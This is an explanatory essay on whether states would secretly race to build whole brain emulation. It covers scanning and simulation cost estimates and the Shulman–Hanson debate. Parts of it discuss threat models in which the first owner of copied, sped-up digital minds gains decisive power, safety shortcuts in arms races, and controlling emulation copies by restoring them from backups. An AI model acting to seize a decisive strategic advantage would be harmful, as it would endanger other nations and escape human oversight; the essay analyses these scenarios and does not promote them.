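# Would states race in secret for whole brain emulation?

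## What whole brain emulation is and what a race for it would look like

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. One running copy of such a model is called an emulation. Nobody has made an emulation of a human being, but some writers expect that whoever runs the first one could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. No race between states to build one is visible today, but a state that shared this expectation might treat brain mapping and neural simulation as governments once treated nuclear physics, working in secret, in a hurry, and with too little care.

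### What counts as an emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning one particular brain in fine detail and building software from the scan that, when run, acts essentially as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), usually known as the roadmap, followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford and set out the first detailed technical plan for doing this. The roadmap takes the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces the inner workings of another machine. It uses "simulation" for something that reproduces only the outward results.

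A footnote in the roadmap puts the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into visible output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state yield nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F also equals f, up to a one-to-one relabeling of states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so no copy would match its original step for step. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, under which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated engineer would then think and act as the living engineer might, without necessarily predicting what the living engineer will do.

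*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction: an emulation must match the original's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Nobody knows which level is enough. Modelling neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) might suffice, or the model might also need hormones, individual proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. The roadmap assumes that below some level, the details stop mattering, which it calls scale separation, and it acknowledges that emulation is infeasible otherwise. Most of the workshop's participants placed that level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside parts of each cell.

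Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation "whole" if it includes 90 percent of a brain's neurons, though on the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they raise the threshold to 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The website's minimum requirements for any emulation are nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the wiring down to the synapse, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as single points that fire, and time steps short enough to follow the firing. Connections do not have to change with experience, as the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also notes. This omission matters for strategy because a copied scientist who could not form new memories would make a poor researcher.

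The roadmap's ranking of possible successes helps show what a government might want. A parts list and a complete scan rank lowest, followed by models that show brain-like activity such as sleep, models with the full human range of behavior and learning, and a model recognizably like one individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. At the top, Sandberg and Bostrom put an emulation that could hold a normal human job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. A state seeking power would want the individual's skills and the ability to do the job, but it might not care whether the emulation is conscious.

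### The three capabilities

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring, and running the model.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Researchers give neurons fluorescent indicators that light up when the neurons are active, or they insert electrodes that measure electrical signals directly. They use some of the recordings to set the model's parameters, such as how readily a neuron fires, then check the finished model against recordings they held back. As of the 2025 report, no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. Larval zebrafish came closest, at about 80 percent.

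Technicians map a brain after death. They preserve it with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and synapses in a brain or a piece of one. Making these maps is called connectomics. In 2025, complete connectomes existed only for small organisms, chiefly the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Even a perfect connectome leaves a lot out, because electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts.

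To run the model, programmers write equations for each neuron, join the neurons according to the connectome, and connect this network to a simulated or robotic body. They can then compare the body's movements with those of the original animal.

The roadmap also listed three capabilities, but they were scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. Recording from living brains now ranks alongside them because wiring alone does not reveal how neurons behave. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* likewise distinguishes scanning, which captures the state of one particular brain, from "functionalization", which supplies the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. They propose learning how function follows from structure in worms, flies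 and fish, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then applying what they learn to larger brains. If they are right, a state pursuing human emulation would spend years studying very small animals, and its work would look much like ordinary neuroscience to outsiders.

Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones progress in the same way, from a simple organism such as *C. elegans* through an insect or snail, a mouse or rat, and a larger mammal to a human being. For the insect or snail, they suggest training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. They include the larger mammal partly so that researchers can study safety before anyone emulates a person.

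### What emulation is not

A computer model can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not be an emulation of one. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes the largest attempt, by Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in China. The model has 86 billion neurons, and the team used an MRI scan of Feng's brain to guide their density and connections. Functional MRI averages tens of thousands of neurons into each point, so it cannot show individual synapses, and the model's wiring at that scale is in effect invented. The model ran 120 times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 14,012 graphics processors, and its predicted scan signals correlated moderately with Feng's real ones. Schons calls it a brain emulation model, but it is a simulation by the stricter definition in the report he co-wrote. An announcement could easily obscure this difference, and a government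 could unveil a model with as many neurons as a human brain without being any closer to copying anyone's brain.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain or sends signals into it, but does not copy the brain. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, which Schons estimates pick up roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons. That is at best about one in 70 million of the brain's neurons. Such devices can contribute recordings, but investing in them for medicine, or even to control weapons, does not by itself mean a state is working on emulation.

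De novo AI, such as today's deep learning systems, is built without copying a particular brain. Its difference from emulation is less clear when it imitates a person, and Zanichelli and colleagues clarify it with the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

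### Why the first owner might gain power

Training a good weapons designer takes decades, but an emulation of one would be software that its owner could copy as often as the available computers allowed. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, lists the advantages of digital minds. They can be copied as quickly as other software, and they can move to faster hardware and think faster than people do. Copies of one person may also cooperate more easily than strangers would. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection pressures would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He also notes that emulations are expected to be able to replace human labor in almost every economic niche. In *The Age of Em*, the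 economist Robin Hanson pictures an economy of emulations copied in entire teams, with most of them running much faster than humans.

Salamon's arithmetic shows why people compare emulation with the atomic bomb. She estimates that the United States led the race to build the bomb by four years. If the leader in an emulation race had a similar lead, and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the emulations could do four thousand years of thinking in that time. She saw this as hopeful because the leader could use those years to design safer AI. But the leader could also use them for weapons, code-breaking or intelligence analysis, and a rival government would have no way of knowing how the leader was using them.

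The dominance premise is that the first state to own a working human emulation could copy its best minds, speed them up, and turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Nobody has tested this premise. Salamon's figure depends on the leader having plenty of fast computers on the day the first emulation works, and Feng's model, which does not copy any particular person's brain, already ran far slower than real time. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that slower computers would make the arrival of emulation more gradual and so safer. They think emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between states if outsiders can easily steal computing time, and that open development would be safer if computers are secure. Weak security would also threaten any lasting monopoly, because a thief could copy the leading state's emulation.

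There is also some doubt about what "first" would mean. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations will come long before whole ones, as noisy and incomplete results slowly accumulate, and that AI developers will adopt the useful parts. If so, much of the advantage of being first might be gone before anyone completed a whole emulation. It is disputed whether the premise is true and whether governments would act on it if they believed it.

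### What would count as a race

A strategic program is research that a state funds and directs mainly for power over rivals, with health and knowledge as secondary aims at most. It becomes a crash program when the state speeds it up with more money, people and parallel attempts. In a race, at least two actors each speed up because they believe a rival may finish first. Two countries are not racing if their neuroscience budgets grow for unrelated reasons, and a country with a secret laboratory is not racing if it has no competitor in mind. The lead is how far the first actor is ahead of the second, in time or in capability.

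Secrecy means hiding aims, results or staff from the public so that rivals cannot learn from them or respond. A safety shortcut means skipping or shortening a test, safeguard or consent procedure to finish sooner, such as going from an emulated mouse to an emulated human without first emulating a larger mammal. Salamon remarks that an arms race over AI can reward "ditching safety for speed". Emulation raises the same worry, except that the thing being tested might be a person.

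If states were racing, four signs should appear:

1. Official documents name emulation as a strategic aim. Support for brain research in general is not enough, since governments have medical reasons for it.
2. Budgets rise in answer to a rival's. The timing and the stated reasons count for more here than the totals.
3. Results or researchers disappear from public view. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so even a few unexplained departures might be noticeable.
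4. Laboratories cut tests and consent procedures. Because mapping destroys the brain, the first people copied would have to agree before they died, and a program in a hurry would be tempted to settle for less.

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A company may stop publishing to protect a patent, and a government may match a rival's budget for prestige. Some signs are also unlikely to appear together, because a state that hid its researchers would probably not publish its aim in a strategy paper. Still, if several appeared together in more than one country, they would be hard to explain except as a race.

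No one has built a human emulation, so no one has seen how governments behave when one is near, and a well-kept secret program would leave little for outsiders to find. The evidence available now is therefore indirect. It consists of engineering estimates, strategic arguments, formal models of races, historical cases such as the Manhattan Project, budgets and official documents, governments' reactions to published brain maps, and existing rules on neurotechnology.

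## Engineering estimates of the cost and time of a crash program

The most detailed budgets in this field are for mapping a mouse brain. Most estimates for a human brain scale up those figures, so they also scale up any error in the mouse budget.

### Mapping a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, estimated what it would take to map every neuron in one mouse brain with electron microscopes. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, gives the main figures. Twenty microscopes would run in parallel for about five years, at a cost of $200-300 million, and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading, in which people correct the tracing software's mistakes, would cost another $7-21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years.

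According to the online summary of Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is consistent with a proofreading cost of $7-21 billion, which works out to $70,000-210,000 for each year of a proofreader's work. A government could finish sooner by hiring more proofreaders, but it would need 20,000 trained proofreaders to finish in five years. The field of brain emulation has fewer than 500 people, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with the neighboring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

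Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, roughly a hundredth of Wellcome's total. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and that further ones would cost tens of millions once the microscopes are paid for. He is optimistic because of three advances.

Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Light cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometers, and many structures in a synapse are ten or twenty times smaller than that, so technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in diapers and swell it to up to twenty times its normal size. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. Zanichelli and colleagues describe dense tracing of neurons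 in small pieces of expanded mouse cortex, and separate systems that imaged entire mouse brains at lower resolution. As of their 2025 report, nobody had imaged an entire mouse brain at the resolution used for the dense tracing.

Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes the version that Payne's nonprofit, E11 Bio, is developing. Researchers use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. Stains reveal the combination, so software can recognize two separated fragments as parts of one cell. Eighteen tags allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so giving each a unique code would take at least 27 tags. Payne had results from part of one brain region, the hippocampus, and planned to increase both the variety of barcodes and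 the imaged volume about tenfold every year. He forecast a mouse connectome within five years, assuming this growth continues.

Automated proofreading has advanced the most. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, includes a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize realistic neuron shapes. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores the resulting shape and rejects implausible ones. Zanichelli and colleagues think recent software of this kind makes it affordable to trace whole cubic millimeters of mammalian brain. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimeters.

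The $100 million figure looks too low on these numbers. Schons credits PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. Applying that reduction to Wellcome's estimate gives a proofreading cost of $90-260 million, not including microscopes. He also gives the tool's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of a person's time, that is about 3,700 working years. To reach $100 million, barcodes and better software would together have to remove most of the remaining labor across a whole brain. The low hundreds of millions seems a safer estimate, though it too extrapolates from small samples. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimeter with about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them.

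### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives volumes of about 500 cubic millimeters for the mouse and 1.2 million for the human. Imaging and storage needs grow with volume, while the computing needed to run a model grows with the number of neurons and synapses, so estimates for a mouse program can't all be scaled to a human one by the same factor.

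| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images at 10 nanometers | 0.5-1 exabyte | 2-2.8 zettabytes |
| Electron microscope time at Wellcome's rate | 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
| First wiring map (Schons) | $100 million to low hundreds of millions | about $100 billion |
| Memory to run a simple model (Schons) | 1-2 terabytes | 1-3 petabytes |

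Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the storage estimates. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10^17 cubes 10 nanometers wide. Storing one byte per cube would take 500 petabytes, which matches Wellcome's figure, and storing two would take one exabyte, which matches the figure from Zanichelli and colleagues. The same calculation for a human brain gives 1.2-2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes), close to Zanichelli and colleagues' range. New compression methods can shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the storage for a human brain to roughly 16-22 exabytes.

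Scaling Wellcome's costs up to a human brain gives $480-720 billion for imaging. Finishing the imaging within ten years would take 24,000 electron microscopes. Proofreading, scaled by the number of neurons, would cost $8-25 trillion. No government could have afforded a human connectome with the methods of 2023. Schons gets his $100 billion by multiplying his newer mouse estimate of $100 million by a thousand. Scaling that estimate by volume instead would give $240 billion.

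He expects the first complete human emulation model to cost "tens of billions", less than the price given for the wiring map that would go into it. The map's price is based on current costs for microscopes and storage, while the model's is for the late 2040s, so he presumably expects prices to fall. He adds that the true cost could easily be ten times higher. A rich state could pay tens of billions over a decade or two without great strain, but several hundred billion dollars would make emulation one of the most expensive projects any government has attempted.

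Estimates that scale proofreading labor only by the number of neurons can be too low. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but its neurons are also larger and have more branches. By Schons's figures, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more to proofread a mouse neuron, so total labor rises about 50,000-fold. If human neurons are harder to trace than mouse neurons, labor will rise more than a thousandfold from mouse to human.

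The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The largest human brain sample imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully proofread 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells.

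Barcodes may not transfer to people, because living cells have to make them. A program would have to deliver new genes throughout a volunteer's brain before the volunteer died. A state that ruled this out would have to rely on better tracing software.

### Running the result

Schons estimates that a human-scale model made of very simple neurons would need 1-3 petabytes of memory, about 10^19 operations a second, and about 20,000 graphics processors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. If each rents for $2 an hour, one emulation running at human speed would cost roughly $25,000-75,000 an hour, or $220-660 million a year. A hundred copies of one engineer would cost $22-66 billion a year.

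These estimates assume that memory limits the machine. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, so a program that recalculated every synapse at every time step, at 10^19 operations a second, would need about 150,000 chips. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could avoid much of that work. It would still have to keep every synapse in memory, and a model that learns needs more memory per synapse than one whose synapses stay fixed. Chips should be far cheaper by the time anyone has a human brain to run on them, so today's hourly price is a poor guide to costs in the 2040s, but the number of synapses to store will stay the same.

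Speed is harder to increase by spending more. Feng's brain-sized model ran 120 times slower than a real brain, even though its neurons had an average of only 600 synapses each, five to ten times too few. Schons attributes the delay mainly to communication, because the processors had to wait for messages from one another. Neurons affect each other within about a millisecond. Salamon imagined the leader's emulations running at a thousand times human speed, which would require the machine to compute and exchange a millisecond's worth of signals in one microsecond. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels only about 200 meters in that time, and a data center full of today's chips could not keep up. A program might get many emulations working at roughly human speed long before it got a few that think a thousand times faster. A four-year lead would then be worth much less than four thousand years of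 thought.

### The missing measurements

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is the main barrier to better models. The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at once, and only by immobilizing the worm. When it moves freely, they record less than a third, because no current software can track how it bends and twists.

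In mice, the best optical methods sample about a million cells some 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion, based on sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, which is 860,000 times as many. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that pace closing the gap would take about 85 years. It may never close, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. More money would pay for more recordings of small regions, but no one knows how to record the whole brain.

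The proposed workaround is to infer what neurons do from their wiring and molecules. A model of the fruit fly brain gives some reason to think this could work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the model, which was built by Philip Shiu, who co-wrote their report, and his colleagues. They took the wiring from the fly connectome, predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits its partners, and fitted only one number, a strength shared by every synapse. The model agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results. But its neurons were silent at rest, it largely left out the chemicals that adjust the brain's overall state, and most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, which a fly is born able to do. An engineer's skills depend on synapses that years of practice have strengthened or weakened, and giving them all the same strength would erase those differences.

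A scan also does not reveal the rules by which synapses change. Imaging at this resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot image the same synapse before and after the animal learns something. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial datasets on such changes in larval zebrafish, although the fish is one of the most likely candidates for an early emulation.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this would matter for copying a particular person. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, but there was no consensus on how fine the necessary detail is. The researchers also asked whether a perfectly preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories,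 given general recordings from other members of the species. The median answer was a 40 percent chance, rising to 62 percent with recordings from the same individual. On the first estimate, a state that scanned its best weapons designer after death would more likely than not lack the information it wanted, even if every later step went perfectly.

Schons expects the first human model to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality, because he thinks researchers will have to combine data from many brains. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars is for that generic model. The dominance premise requires a copy of a chosen expert, which would cost more and come later, and he does not estimate its cost.

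### How long the experts expect it to take

Schons estimates that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, would take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He says the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which extends his range for the human to the end of the century. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, also estimates three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish in *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (2026), and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The article offers little independent support, because it is about the report that Schons led and one of the report's authors works at the institute.

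The survey's respondents were more cautious. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people listed in the programs of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 replies from the first group (a 12.1 percent response rate) and 279 from the second (7.3 percent). They asked by which year "a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of each species would exist, and defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behavior nobody could distinguish from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that one would exist.

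| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human median is about 75 years later than Schons's central date, partly because the survey asked about a copy of one particular brain, while Schons is forecasting a generic model. Respondents also had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, and most had not seen the results from PATHFINDER, which came out the following year. Schons, meanwhile, has spent a year immersed in the subject and wants the field to grow, and people in that position tend to be optimistic. The survey's dates seem more accurate for a complete copy of a known individual, though few respondents build brain models professionally with that goal in mind.

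Neither forecast assumes a crash program. Survey respondents were not asked to assume unlimited government spending, and Schons assumes large but ordinary scientific investment. A state in a hurry could presumably succeed sooner than either forecast, though how much sooner is an open question.

### What a crash program could speed up

Extra money would speed up imaging the most. A hundred electron microscopes could do in one year the work that Wellcome planned for twenty microscopes to do in five. Tracing and proofreading are also easy to split among many computers and people, and a state could buy more computing capacity. It could also pay several teams to try rival imaging methods at once, since it could afford for most of them to fail.

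Other steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Learning from small animals before moving on to mammals requires data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual. The closest thing to such a dataset comes from a larval zebrafish project that groups at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus began in 2019. They needed hundreds of attempts to record some 70,000 neurons in a single fish and scan the same brain, and Schons expected the connectome only in 2026. The project had cost more than $10 million. Ten times as much money would have paid for more fish, but each attempt depended on what the team had learned from earlier failures.

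Schons doubts that AI will remove this kind of delay. It can speed up tracing and analysis, but chemicals still take time to act on tissue, and some laboratory skills take years of hands-on practice to learn. Even if a government doubled the salaries of the few hundred existing specialists, it would still have to wait for the next few hundred to train.

It could also run the stages in parallel. Chemically fixed tissue can be stored, so a program could preserve human brains now and begin imaging them while its biologists were still working on fish. That might save a decade, but the program would have to choose which proteins to label before anyone knew which ones matter. If it chose wrongly, it would have spent tens of billions of dollars on images that could not be turned into a working mind, and it would have destroyed the brain it imaged.

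## Arguments that states would, or would not, race for the first emulation

A government would pay for such a program only if it expected to gain a great deal from finishing first. Carl Shulman has argued that states would expect enough to race. Robin Hanson thinks the leader would gain less than Shulman supposes, and that a race is not inevitable. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which Shulman and Hanson debated this, with contributions from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist James Miller.

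### Shulman's case for racing

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) compares controlling nuclear weapons with controlling software that could match skilled people, whether programmers write it from scratch or copy it from human brains. He developed the argument for racing in his replies to Hanson and in a 2011 abstract, written with Stuart Armstrong, on AI arms races. The argument is that a technical lead could become an overwhelming military advantage, that a lead of a few years or even months would be enough, and that states can concentrate resources and keep secrets.

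Shulman and Armstrong argue that machine researchers would speed up all research, so a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology. The leader might then be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. They do not base this claim on robot weapons. A state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Their abstract is about AI in general, and the argument is weaker for emulations that run at about human speed, as the first ones might. The leader would also have to build and test its new weapons at the ordinary pace.

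Emulation might weaken nuclear deterrence in another way. Shulman's paper on superorganisms describes a hypothetical first strike that would destroy the enemy but bring retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attackers. People would see this as a disaster, but a group of emulations that routinely deleted and restored its members might not. The argument holds only if emulations are in charge and their backups survive, since a government of living people would still risk losing its cities. Specialists have not settled how even more powerful systems would affect deterrence. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, asks whether AI with general human-level abilities would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors.

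It is easier to accept that governments could supply the resources. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman notes that a government could give the project a large share of the nation's server farms. He doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, and thinks governments would sooner let citizens own nuclear missiles. The Center on Long-Term Risk's "International cooperation vs. AI arms race" makes a similar case about AI, citing the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. These examples show what a government can do once it decides to act, but they are weak evidence that it would decide to pursue emulation.

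Shulman said that military projects can keep secrets for a long time if their staff believe in the cause. An emulation project could choose loyal people to copy, test the copies exhaustively, and restore them from an earlier saved state if their views began to drift. Hanson replied that early emulations would be ordinary human minds, that even twins fight, and that ideologues split into factions. Shulman's precautions also would not protect the project's early years, because living people would have to build the first emulation.

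Shulman used a short equation to explain why a brief lead might be enough. Let s be the stock of research already done on emulation design, measured in researcher-years. Let h be the amount of computing hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then research accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who do more research. Suppose efficiency, e, rises in proportion to the stock of research, s, so that e = ks. With an amount of hardware h, the stock of research then doubles every ln 2/(hk) years, and with ten times as much hardware it doubles ten times as fast. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Shulman did not estimate which curve is more accurate, and nobody has data on it.

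He also assumed that running an emulated engineer would already cost less than hiring a living one. At today's prices, running one emulation at human speed would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so his feedback loop might not start until long after the first emulation. The important lead would be in making emulations cheap, and a rival could use the years in between to catch up.

Miller thought that an expensive first emulation would set off the race. In "Billion Dollar Bots", he imagined a group that spent $300 million renting computers for a thousand hours to run one emulation at a tenth of human speed. The emulation would be useless as a worker, but everyone would expect the price to fall. He predicted that governments would then spend trillions on their own Manhattan Projects, and that the United States and China would each take big risks with safety whatever the other did.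 If he is right, the absence of a race today is weak evidence of what states would do after a successful demonstration.

### Hanson's case against a race

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson describes a commercial contest, leaving aside competition from de novo AI. He thinks an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but that nobody could persuade an investor with that much money to fund it, because there are "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around". He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. He cannot imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

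The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper. Hanson expected this to depend mostly on many small improvements, some of which rivals could find first. Selling emulations would bring in vast revenue but also leak information, and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Hanson compared emulation to other technologies that lower costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which he considered good only for war. Countries that bought the leader's services would share in the gains.

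Hanson returned to the subject in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the cooperation that Shulman expected from loyal copies. A group that kept replacing its members with fresh copies of one person would also lose what each had learned on the job. Hanson accepted that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than people do, but saw no reason to expect one that ruled a whole civilization.

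Shulman answered that trade restrains the powerful only while other people's labor is worth paying for. Cheap emulations could push wages below what a living person needs to survive, and would upset the military balance. A company director who foresaw this would have little reason to sell emulations, since the profits might soon be worthless.

Hanson's argument works better for companies than for governments. A company has to sell something to pay its investors, while a state could use its emulations for intelligence or weapons research without selling anything. Hanson also granted that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. He meant this as a limit on what the leader could achieve, but dominance on that scale would still attract an ambitious government.

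They also disagreed about how far fear of a race could cause one. Hanson thought Shulman, Yudkowsky and Miller were assuming that every government would expect total war and prepare for it, which would help bring the war about. Shulman replied that peace was possible but required either trust in the leader's motives or, as he preferred, treaties backed by inspections. Shulman and Armstrong later argued that states would gain more from agreements to control advanced AI than from agreements to control nuclear weapons, but would find compliance harder to check.

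Neither side had a comparable event to observe, so arguments like theirs cannot establish how likely a decisive lead is or what any government believes. They can still show what would follow from certain beliefs and expose assumptions, such as Shulman's that hardware would be cheap or Hanson's that the motive for development would be commercial.

### Whether governments would notice

A state can join a race only if its leaders recognize that one is possible. In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In the online discussion that followed, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a commenter wrote that Hanson separately argued that states are "too stupid to notice" early emulation or AI technology and see how much it would change. These are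 an opponent's words, and Hanson might have put the point more carefully.

The commenter was not convinced. Another participant asked whether this could be true of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, or of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, since watching for such things is their job. This participant thought government specialists would certainly understand the technology, and that the question was whether senior officers would listen to them and get approval to act.

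Hanson's remark about investors suggests that approval might be hard to get because a minister who hears many extravagant technical claims can't easily pick out the true one. A specialist asking for $300 billion to copy a brain would probably be turned away today, but might do much better after someone had emulated a mouse. Whether governments notice in time therefore depends partly on whether someone convincingly emulates an animal well before human emulation becomes possible.

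### Which component arrives last

Hanson has argued that the order in which computing power, scanning and cell models become good enough affects how suddenly emulation will arrive. If computing power is last, many teams can see emulation coming and prepare for it. If cell modeling is last, one team's insight could suddenly make emulation possible.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) gives rough numbers for these possibilities. Sandberg assigned probability distributions to the required level of detail, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience, then ran 100,000 random scenarios. Computing was the last to be ready in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With a different set of historical data on computing, the shares were 32, 51 and 17 percent. Sandberg warns that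 the results mostly reflect his own guesses.

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have emulated small animals, and anyone can estimate when emulating a human brain will become affordable. Governments would have plenty of warning, and hiding the goal would achieve little. A state could still gain a lead by outspending its rivals. If the price of computing halved every two years, a project with ten times a rival's budget could afford the necessary machine almost seven years sooner. But it might be able to run only one emulation, at great expense. In Sandberg's scenarios of this kind, a million dollars buys at most one emulation when the technology first works. States could therefore race openly, but being first would bring only a modest advantage.

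Scanning is the component that money can speed up most, so a crash program makes the most sense if scanning is the last component to be ready. The winner would then already have good models and could have enough computers to run many copies of the first person it scanned. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones*, notes that abundant computing would allow the population of emulations to grow extremely fast. But rivals could also move quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with $1-2 billion in components, and a peak workforce of 1,500-4,000 people. A rich rival that knew how the scanner worked might be only a year or two behind, so the leader would have good reason to hide the design and guard the scan.

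If cell modeling is the last required technology to mature, there may be very little warning before the first emulation. Sandberg says a breakthrough could come when most people think the field has made no progress for years. Powerful computers and complete scans might already be available to the successful team, which would have strong reason to keep quiet while it used them. But no government could plan for this with much confidence, because nobody knows in advance which laboratory will have the insight or what it will cost. States would therefore be unlikely to race beforehand, though they might rush to steal or reproduce the result once they heard of it.

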